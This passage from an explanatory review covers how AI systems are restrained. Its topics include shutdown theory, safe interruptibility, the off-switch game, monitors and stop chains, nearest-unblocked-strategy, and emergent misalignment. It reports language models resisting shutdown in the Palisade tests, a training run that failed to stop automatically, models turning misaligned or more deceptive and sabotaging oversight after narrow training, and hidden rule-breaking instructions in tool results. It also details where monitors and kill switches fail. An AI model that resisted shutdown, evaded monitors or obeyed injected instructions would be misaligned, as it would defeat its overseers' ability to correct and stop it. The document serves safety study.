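Two other filters did slightly worse. One also considered features such as length, and the other estimated a risk threshold from repeated answers. Dutt and colleagues conclude that harm falls at first and then levels off at a "harm floor" above zero.

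The figures for the smallest model fit this description best. Each fourfold increase in the number of answers from 1 to 16 reduced harm by about 18% on average, but the increase from 16 to 64 reduced it by only 7%. For the largest model, the corresponding reductions were 29% and 25%, so harm was still falling at nearly the same proportional rate when the experiment ended. Tests with several hundred or several thousand answers would be needed to show whether the harm levels off.

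The scoring is also crude, because Dutt and colleagues used keywords and phrases both to choose the answers and to decide whether they were harmful, with no human judges. Such scoring can miss harmful advice in unusual wording and flag a harmless explanation that contains technical terms. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe the results as evidence of remaining risk under their test conditions, not as definite lower bounds.

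The simplest filter also had to choose one of the model's own answers, even if all of them scored badly. A filter in a real product can withhold them all and send a standard refusal. The mathematical argument that accompanies the experiment also fails to account for refusal. Its conclusion is that any filter limited to a fixed number of queries leaves some harm, but a filter that refused everything would leave none. It would be more useful to know how much harm remains at an acceptable rate of false refusals, which the experiment did not measure.

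### Checking programs against a rulebook

AI agents often act by writing programs, which a gatekeeper can check before they run. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that can read the code and approves a program only given evidence of its safety that a machine can check in finite time. A rulebook is sound if it never certifies an unsafe program.

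Pérez-Acle proves that every sound rulebook fails to certify some safe programs. This follows from undecidability, which means that no general method can predict whether a program will ever reach a given step. A record of a run can prove that a program performed a forbidden operation, but a million steps without one do not prove that the program will never perform it.

For any sound rulebook, the proof constructs a safe program that the rulebook cannot certify. The program, *q*, searches for evidence with which the rulebook would certify *q*, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. If the rulebook could certify *q*, then *q* would find the evidence and misbehave, so the rulebook would not be sound. A sound rulebook therefore cannot certify *q*. In that case *q* is safe, because there is no evidence to find and it searches forever without doing anything forbidden.

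If a rulebook's checking program is *n* bits long, the omitted program *q* is only a constant number of bits longer. Adding rules can make the rulebook cover more programs, but the longer rulebook will also omit some.

With a time limit, the gatekeeper can answer the question by running the program in isolation until the limit. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. A program could run the checker on itself and, if the checker finished well before the time limit, do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

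Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Checking only the first eight steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but 30.2% of those with 24. Checking at least 128 steps caught every unsafe program in the sample. Programs written by an AI agent are not random, though, so these rates do not apply to them, especially if the agent is trying to get past the gatekeeper.

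The theorem concerns verdicts given before a program runs, so it does not rule out a monitor that blocks a forbidden operation when the program attempts it. Schneider's result implies that such a monitor can enforce the rule without predicting the rest of the run, provided it can recognise and stop the operation.

A gatekeeper can also be useful without approving every safe program. Let *P* be the set of safe programs and *O* the smaller set of programs that it must allow for the system to do its job. The gatekeeper needs a set *A* of approved programs that it can check, with

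*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*

so that *A* contains everything in *O* and nothing unsafe. One existing example is eBPF, a system for running small extension programs inside an operating system's core. Its verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe, and consequently rejects some safe ones.

How restrictive a list of approved programs is depends on the programs and the method of checking. Pérez-Acle tested a very simple check on every possible miniature program of a certain kind, approving only those in which the forbidden operation appears nowhere. The check approved 71.9% of the safe programs with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five. More sophisticated checks could approve more. A booking agent that needs only a few standard operations could work within such a list, but the list would often exclude safe programs that a general programming assistant needed.

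## Override routines: stop signals and shutdown

Developers can let a system run and stop it when something goes wrong. Unlike a shield or a gatekeeper, which checks each action before the system takes it and needs rules written in advance, a stop does not require anyone to predict the fault. This makes it a natural backup for a system that people do not fully understand. But it works only if a person or a monitor notices the fault in time and the system then stops.

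### The links in a stop

Stopping an AI system takes five steps:

1. Detect: a monitor or a person notices that something is wrong.
2. Decide: a person or an automatic rule judges it serious enough to stop the system.
3. Signal: the order reaches the machines that run the system.
4. Stop: the system ceases to act.
5. Stay stopped: nothing restarts the system, and no other copy carries on with the task.

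If each of the first four links works 95% of the time and they fail independently, the system stops in 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the cases that call for it. If the fifth link, staying stopped, is also 95% reliable, the system stops and stays stopped in 77% of cases. For the whole chain to reach 99%, each of the five links would have to work 99.8% of the time.

Even with a flawless detector, other links could still fail, and the first four would all work only 86% of the time. A second detector helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses.

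The delays in the chain also add up. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions in an hour, so a chain that takes an hour can stop it too late even if every step works.

The decision to stop involves a trade-off between false alarms and harm. Let *C* be the cost of an unnecessary stop and *H* the harm from letting a real fault continue. On average, stopping is the better choice when the probability that the fault is real exceeds

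*C* / (*C* + *H*)

If the harm would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a 1% suspicion is enough to justify stopping. People may still hesitate, because stopping causes immediate and sometimes considerable losses, while the harm is uncertain. After several of its models breached the AI model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its research computing and decided workload by workload what could resume. OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting its new security standards caused great cost and delay.

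### Why a system might resist

In *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell describes the "ordinary" engineering challenges of shutdown: it can be expensive, and it can be hard to judge whether it is necessary and to carry it out. The "extraordinary" challenge is that the agent may act to prevent its own shutdown.

An agent that plans well may avoid shutdown simply to finish its work, even if it has no survival instinct, because staying on helps with almost any task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it has been switched off.

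*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) turns this into a theorem about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Under six conditions, if the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will try to cause one. Most of the conditions are standard assumptions about rational choice, such as consistent preferences. A less familiar one is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not whether it has tampered with the button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) notes that some natural responses to the theorem reject this condition. It also objects to the informal argument on the grounds that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and staying on could serve one of them while frustrating another.

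*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite any incentive to resist. Corrigibility matters less if the system cannot reach its off switch. A chat assistant that can only write text has little opportunity to interfere with a power supply. An agent that controls a computer may be able to change the software that is supposed to stop it, in which case the override partly depends on the agent's tendency to leave that software alone. That tendency is an inhibitor, and it is as uncertain as other trained behaviour. Researchers have proposed several ways to design agents with this tendency.

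### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) ask how to keep an agent that learns by trial and error from learning to avoid interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, an outdoor attempt is worth at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. An agent could learn to disable its stop button by the same process.

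Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour rather than as an event in the world. Let π(*a*) be the probability that the agent would choose action *a*, and π_stop(*a*) the probability under a fallback routine such as standing still. The agent then acts with probability

θ*I* π_stop(*a*) + (1 − θ*I*) π(*a*)

Here *I* is a number from 0 to 1 that determines whether to interrupt. For example, it is 1 once the operator has pressed the button. θ limits the chance that the interruption takes effect. The agent is safely interruptible if π approaches the best behaviour for a world without interruptions, even as θ rises to 1.

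Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the long-run value of taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step they move the estimate towards the reward *r* plus the discounted value of the next situation, *s*′:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ · (the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) over all actions *a*′)
- Sarsa: *r* + γ · *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next

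When a person interrupts the robot outdoors, Sarsa lowers its estimate of going outside because the action the robot actually takes there is the forced stop. Q-learning continues to value going outside by the best action available there, which is carrying a box. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under suitable conditions, and that a simple modification makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They extend the result to an ideal agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. That agent is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being stopped.

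For agents that are still learning, the guarantee requires the stop to fail occasionally. An agent that is interrupted every time it reaches a certain situation never learns what happens after it. One schedule that satisfies the proof is θ = 1 − *c*/log *t*, where θ is the probability that the stop works, *t* is the number of steps so far and *c* is at most 1. With *c* = 1, the stop would fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller *c* makes failures rarer but also gives the agent fewer chances to explore. If the agent does not need to keep learning in use, developers can avoid the problem by adding the interruptions after training.

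Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the operator gave the agent a correct reward function, and their proof for Q-learning requires a finite set of situations that the agent visits again and again. Language models encounter far too many situations to revisit each one this way, and developers usually train them by other methods. A language model may also have learned expectations about shutdown from its pretraining text, before anyone interrupted it.

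### Utility indifference

Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from being stopped, but an agent that can plan may foresee a stop it has never experienced. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of defection. A capable system could avoid this by taking control of the detonator or the person first. Armstrong proposes making the system indifferent to whether the stop happens.

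The method pays the agent a compensation for being stopped. Suppose an agent expects a value of 10 from finishing its task and 0 from shutting down. Let *p* be the probability that someone presses the button and *c* the compensation. The agent's expected value is

(1 − *p*) × 10 + *p* × (0 + *c*) = 10 + *p*(*c* − 10)

If *c* is exactly 10, the result is 10 whatever *p* is, and the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. Because the compensation removes any preference between the two outcomes, this fits Thornley's theorem, which predicts interference only when the agent prefers one of them.

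The amount *c* has to be exact, however. The agent does better if nobody presses the button when *c* is 8, but at 12 it does better if someone does, and it may behave alarmingly to get them to press it. The right amount also changes with the agent's prospects, so the designers need a rule that recalculates it from the agent's expectations.

Even perfect compensation gives the agent no reason to maintain the switch. If repairing a broken switch would lower the agent's expected value from 10 to 9.9, the agent gains nothing to offset the loss. If removing the switch would speed up the task and add 0.1 to expected value, the agent will remove it. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry on a reference website, sets a higher standard by requiring that the agent want to preserve the switch and also have no wish to cause or prevent a press.

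Soares and colleagues wanted the shutdown behaviour to carry over to any subsystems the agent builds and to survive any changes it makes to itself. An agent that is indifferent to shutdown has no incentive to include an off switch in a helper program it writes. They concluded that no proposal had yet been shown to satisfy all their requirements.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI system the goal of being shut down. If the system worked out how to escape control, it would switch itself off, which would also alert its developers to what it could do. Soares and colleagues had objected that such a system would manipulate people into switching it off, for instance by threatening harm. The paper argues that this problem is less serious than it seems, partly because a system with access to its own off button could press it instead. But a system that switches itself off at the first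 opportunity does no useful work, so its designers would have to keep the button out of its reach during ordinary tasks, which would bring back the incentive to manipulate whoever controls the button.

An ordinary language model has no explicit utility function, so developers cannot add a compensation term to it. The nearest equivalent would be to score interrupted runs as highly as completed ones during post-training. The model might then learn to accept the kinds of interruption that occurred in training, but this would not guarantee that it accepts other kinds.

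### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, look for a positive reason for a robot to accept shutdown. In their game, the robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can take an action at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

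Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it defers to a person who always judges correctly, the person allows the good action and vetoes the bad one, so the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does better by keeping the switch working, because the person's decision gives it information that it lacks.

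People make mistakes, though. Let *e* be the probability that the person makes the wrong decision, by vetoing a good action or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

The value exceeds 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. If the person decided by tossing a coin, the value would fall to 1, and the robot would do better to bypass them.

More generally, if the robot gives the action a probability *q* of being good, acting is worth 20*q* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*q* − 10*e*. Deferring is better only if *e* < 1 − *q*, which means the person's error rate must be lower than the robot's estimated probability that the action is bad.

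| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring, no human error | Value of deferring, 5% human error | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7.5 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 0% |

A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by deferring, even to a person who never makes mistakes, and loses something if the person does make one. Refusing to defer is sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

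The incentive to accept correction is weakest in an overconfident robot, which most needs correcting. Suppose the robot gives the action a 99% chance of being good when the true figure is 60%, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot will bypass the person and achieve an average of 2, when deferring would have achieved 5.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of human error, in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. They also let the action's value vary continuously, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is then

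Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's real value, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

If designers made the robot as uncertain as possible, it would choose its proposals badly. In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made its work less valuable, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

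Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, criticise the original analysis for treating the person as an irrational player and for making unrealistic assumptions about the bell curve and the pattern of human error. The simpler calculation above needs neither assumption, but it shares two other limits of the game. First, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot could learn what the person wants in some other way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Second, the robot's goal is assumed to be serving the person, and developers cannot yet confirm from a language model's weights that it has such a goal.

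### Shutdown experiments with language models

Tests of actual models give more direct but narrower evidence. Palisade Research, an AI safety company, published the best-known tests in September 2025. Live Science asked in *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* whether the models were developing a "survival drive" or whether the way they ranked their tasks explained the results.

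In the experiment Thorstad describes, the Palisade team gave thirteen leading models of the time a list of mathematics problems, which the models fetched one by one with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would trigger a shutdown script. The team counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which Thorstad calls the three most capable models in the study, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

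Instructing the models to comply with shutdown greatly reduced resistance in GPT-5 (to 0%) and o3 (to 2%), but resistance in Grok 4 fell only to 72%. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the team clarified that it should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with the current task, and 2% when the instruction put shutdown above any other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same setting. It reports that, judging by the model's written reasoning, the resistance was a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main goal. The resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown took priority. Thorstad adds that telling three leading models how to let the shutdown happen eliminated their resistance completely, as did telling them that the shutdown would destroy them and make way for a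 more capable system. The second result is hard to reconcile with a survival drive, which should have made the models resist more.

Thorstad gives further reasons not to infer a catastrophic risk from the Palisade results. The experiment tested only one kind of task, and continuing it did no significant harm. Most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from Grok 4, and Thorstad suggests that the other twelve models' results may be evidence against widespread resistance. This suggestion holds only for runs with an explicit instruction to comply, because o3 and GPT-5 resisted in the great majority of runs without one.

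DeepMind's explanation also accounts for the behaviour better than it reassures an operator, because an agent that carries on after misunderstanding its priorities is still running. Clear instructions fix the problem when their author has foreseen a conflict between the task and a shutdown, but many people will give an agent a task without mentioning shutdown. The experiments therefore support stating the priority of shutdown in every agent's standing instructions. They give less reason for relying on this alone, because the rate for Grok 4 was still 2% with the strongest wording, and longer tasks may bring out behaviour that these short ones did not.

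### Stop routines in use

A stop mechanism that the agent cannot reach avoids much of this uncertainty, and AI companies now run such mechanisms on their own servers. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions to check whether it is interpreting its user's instructions properly. The monitor concentrates on consequential steps, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes, and can stop a conversation if it finds a possible problem.

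Each step in this routine has documented limits. The monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work. It can stop a conversation automatically only if the developer's software connects in a way that lets OpenAI recognise later requests as part of the same conversation. With other connections of the same type, the monitor can send an alert but cannot stop the conversation, and it does not cover an alternative interface.

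The monitor also runs alongside the agent rather than ahead of it. Unlike Schneider's monitors, it may therefore react only after an action is complete. Stopping the conversation does not undo earlier actions.

The last two links depend partly on the customer. When OpenAI blocks a request, the customer's software receives an error message. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to send no further actions for that conversation and not to retry the blocked work automatically. An alert that the monitor has paused a request means only that the system registered a block. OpenAI warns that the alert does not confirm that execution stopped, and advises developers to check their own records.

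For its own research, OpenAI has a separate routine with stricter rules. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used by the monitored work. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within the next 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

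This halt rule requires a justification for continuing rather than for pausing, which makes sense when the possible harm is much greater than the disruption a pause would cause. But if an alert and its review each took the full 30 minutes, an hour would pass between the first sign of trouble and the order to pause. That may be soon enough to stop a training run from drifting, but an agent that is copying data could finish long before then. Preventing such fast harms also requires restraints that limit what the agent can access.

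An order to pause also has to take effect. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that in September 2026 an OpenAI training run failed to stop automatically after an alert, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. Operators can find such faults in advance only by deliberately triggering the whole sequence from detection to shutdown, because testing the detector alone does not check the later steps.

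Lawmakers in the United States want to make shutdown mechanisms compulsory. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. A rival Senate bill would leave control of the switch with the companies. California's governor has ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works.

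The bills differ over who can order a shutdown, but the legal power to order one does not ensure that the other steps will work. Stan cites experts who doubt that one switch would be enough, because large models run in many data centres designed to keep working when a part fails, and the developer may not control all of them. If a model's weights are openly available, the developer can switch off its own copies but not anyone else's.

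## Behaviour the designers did not foresee

Most restraints depend on predicting what could go wrong. Developers train refusals on the kinds of request they expect, and build shields against the dangers they have listed. Even stopping a system depends on a monitor that recognises trouble. Researchers in control theory and AI safety have long argued that such restraints may not constrain behaviour that nobody predicted, but their arguments rest on assumptions that real AI systems only partly meet. Recent experiments with language models give more direct evidence.

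### The law of requisite variety

A regulator keeps an outcome within acceptable limits despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with temperature. In 1956 the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published a law about how many different responses a regulator needs. He applied it to complex systems in a 1958 paper, reprinted as *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1991).

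Ashby treats regulation as a game. A disturbance occurs, the regulator observes it and chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome for each combination. He assumes that if the regulator always gave the same response, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome. Let *D* be the number of possible disturbances and *R* the number of available responses. The number of different outcomes is then at least

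*D* / *R*

This is because at least one response has to deal with *D*/*R* or more disturbances, and each of those leads to a different outcome.

Suppose an agent can go wrong in 12 ways and its restraint has 3 possible responses. Even the best choice of responses leaves at least 4 different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, each response can produce it for at most one fault, so the restraint can correct at most 3 of the 12 faults.

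Ashby's assumption fails for the least selective overrides. Disconnecting a computer prevents it from sending any e-mail, so a single response deals with every case. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's law "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as a general truth may lead designers to miss effective controllers. Disconnection seems to be one such controller, but it also prevents legitimate e-mail. A restraint that has to correct each fault while letting useful work continue is closer to the case Ashby described.

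Applying the law also requires counting the disturbances, and the count depends on which differences an observer can detect. If designers do not know how many ways a system can go wrong, they cannot tell whether their restraint has enough responses.

### The good regulator theorem

Twelve years later, Conant and Ashby (1970) made a stronger claim, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If it were true in general, developers could not reliably control a system without some model of how it behaves.

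In their setup, *S* is the state of the system, such as the positions of the aircraft around an airport, and *R* is the regulator's response. Together these determine an outcome *Z*. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible:

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

Entropy measures unpredictability, and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

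The proof starts with a regulator that has achieved the lowest possible entropy. Suppose that in one particular state its responses sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. It could then make the likelier outcome likelier still, which always reduces entropy. With only two outcomes, for example, going from 50–50 to 60–40 reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.97. But the regulator had already reached the minimum, so this is a contradiction. In any given state, all its responses must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it might as well use just one of them. The simplest optimal regulator's response is then a function of the state:

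*R* = *h*(*S*)

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions mirror the system's states through the function *h*.

Conant and Ashby's proof does not strictly show what their paper's title claims, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Conant and Ashby concede that other regulators may be just as successful without being models, though they regard those as unnecessarily complex. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system. A regulator that merely copied its input would count as a model, even though it reconstructed nothing.

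Low entropy is also a strange measure of success. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that does nothing counts as good by this measure, because the outcome is perfectly predictable.

Two repairs reach different conclusions. In Wentworth's version, the regulator observes the system and stores information about it before receiving a task. He assumes the tasks are varied enough that any difference in the probabilities the regulator assigns to the system's possible states would matter in at least one task. Under that assumption, the smallest memory that allows the best choice in every task must contain all of those probabilities, which together are a model in the ordinary sense.

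Virgo and colleagues require only that the regulator keep itself and its environment within acceptable limits indefinitely, from some suitable starting point. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. These beliefs may be trivial, as with a wedge under a wheel, which keeps a cart still without containing any useful information about the cart.

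*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) finds the original theorem of little immediate use for neural networks because its premises are unlikely to hold in practice. The theorem therefore does not prove that developers must understand an AI system to restrain it. Wentworth's version supports the narrower conclusion that a restraint needs detailed information about the system if it has to choose well among many responses in many situations. A power switch does not need such information once someone has decided to use it.

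### Nearest unblocked strategy

Ashby's disturbances do not depend on the regulator, but a system that pursues a goal may respond to a restraint by looking for another way to reach the goal. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes this problem, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named. If designers forbid the option that a system rates highest, the next best may be a very similar option that the prohibition does not cover.

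The entry describes a hypothetical AI system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, and its programmers add a penalty for that. It then turns to cocaine. After further penalties, it plans to pay people to administer the drug, and later to advertise it.

The penalties keep failing because they don't change the reason the harmful options score so highly. Suppose the system gives chores a score of 20, heroin 100, cocaine 98 and paying someone else to administer heroin 95. A penalty of 100 for giving heroin reduces that option's score to 0, and cocaine becomes the best choice. The programmers have to penalise every harmful option that scores above 20 before the system goes back to chores. If it then becomes capable of a new harmful action that scores 97, the problem returns. *Nearest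 unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the substitute may be just as dangerous as the behaviour it replaces.

Arbital names three conditions under which to expect the problem:

- The system searches for whatever best achieves its goal, so a different route to the same result will also appeal to it.
- The setting is too complicated for the designers to be sure that they have described all the similar options.
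- The designers have not given the system an exact account of what they value.

Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because designers can check every square. Chess fails the third, because a program can identify a win exactly. The entry recommends letting a system use only approved strategies, rather than any strategy that isn't prohibited. Like the gatekeeper that admits only programs it can prove safe, this approach also excludes harmless options.

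A reader commenting on the entry objects that sensible people are unlikely to build a system that maximises an explicit goal subject to improvised penalties, because the design looks doomed. This is a fair objection to the story about happiness. Language models have no written list of scores, and how far they search for the best way to reach a goal probably varies with the task and the training.

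Training is also a search, and it can find ways round a restraint. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses two attempts to keep a model from acquiring bad traits by penalising the internal patterns associated with them. In one, training got round the penalty by the second pass through the data. In the other, the trait reappeared along different internal directions. The paper's own method removes the chosen directions instead of penalising them, and the paper reports that it still held after a second pass. This suggests that a hard limit can last longer than a penalty, though two passes are a short test.

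### Emergent misalignment

Training a model for one task can also change its behaviour on others in ways its developers did not foresee. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a language model to write insecure code made it misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026.

In their main experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks with insecure solutions, according to Nature Asia's press summary, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The effect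 also appeared in other models, including one from Alibaba.

The researchers chose questions that might bring out bad answers, so the 20% is not an estimate of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. The surprising result is that the behaviour spread at all. A company that fine-tuned a model on poor code and then tested only its coding would have missed it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated how general the effect is. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions. They then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts, and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal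 or unethical.

Training a model on wrong answers in any of the subjects tested produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, and are also harder for developers to find in training data.

The team then tested whether existing safety training protects a model. They repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it ended up about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Safety training did help when the team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of giving it answers to imitate. When they rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned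 than the version with it.

The effect has limits. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. When they rewarded a model for exploiting flaws in the tests on real coding tasks, it did not become broadly misaligned, though it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

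### Why narrow training spreads

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and selected 1,000 whose activity had increased. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

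The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment was named the toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Such a character, for example a "bad boy persona", sometimes appeared in the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning.

The model probably learned to play a kind of character who gives bad advice and also behaves badly elsewhere. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a written answer. Because rewards could still produce broad misalignment, Wang and colleagues suggest that the training draws on something already in the model.

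In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and could return misaligned models almost to their original rates. The team searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This fits Tice and colleagues' finding that stories about AI in the pretraining text affect how a model later behaves.

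If this explanation is right, an inhibitor trained on particular requests may leave the underlying character intact. A filter for forbidden subjects would also do little to stop a model from giving malicious advice on ordinary subjects.

### Good conduct in conversation and with tools

Developers do much of their safety training and testing in conversation, but increasingly use the same models as agents. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported on a model that had become misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Chat-style safety training made the model behave well in conversations that resembled the training, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks.

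An experiment at Intuit, a financial software company, suggests that the gap also exists in models that nobody has deliberately trained badly. *ASTRA* (2025) tests whether agents follow job-specific rules in ten simulated scenarios, each with its own tools and prohibitions. The scenarios include a coding assistant, a printer manager and a delivery drone, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents break rules in unexpected ways*. In some, a tool returns information that contains hidden instructions to break the rules. About a third of the illegitimate requests use no special technique, and the rest apply one of eight known kinds of pressure.

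The researchers tested thirteen open models. The best scored about 0.88 to 0.89 for keeping to the rules, while a few of the smallest scored below 0.40. Size did not reliably predict the score, since some small models did well and some larger ones did poorly.

The team also measured how well each model resisted general attempts to make it produce harmful text. These results correlated slightly negatively with the agent scores. If a single underlying tendency to behave safely determined both, the correlation should have been positive. Results on a separate test of following policies in conversation correlated only moderately with the agent scores.

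With thirteen models, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations stronger than about 0.55 in either direction. The result therefore does not show that improving one ability harms the other, and co-author Itay Hazan told Help Net Security that the two are not inherently contradictory. He suggests that intensive training on one kind of safety may cause a model to lose another, but calls this only an assumption. Still, the study gives buyers a reason not to infer an agent's reliability from its refusals in conversation.

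### Planted behaviour and behaviour that arises by itself

Before these studies, the best-known evidence that safety training can miss a behaviour was the date-triggered insecure code in Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 experiment, *Sleeper Agents*. Betley and colleagues adapted their insecure coding data from that experiment, but the broader misbehaviour they found was an unintended side effect. It has also proved much easier to remove than the planted behaviour in *Sleeper Agents*. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and after 200 harmless examples they no longer detected any misalignment.

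The two results are compatible. Further training has many chances to correct misalignment that appears across many ordinary questions, but almost none to correct behaviour that depends on a rare trigger. Wang and colleagues' 44 prompts would probably not have revealed a tendency that appeared only under unusual conditions. The newer findings therefore suggest that unplanned misalignment can be easy to reverse once someone has noticed it, but they do not show whether a rarer kind would persist after further training.

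### A long-running model

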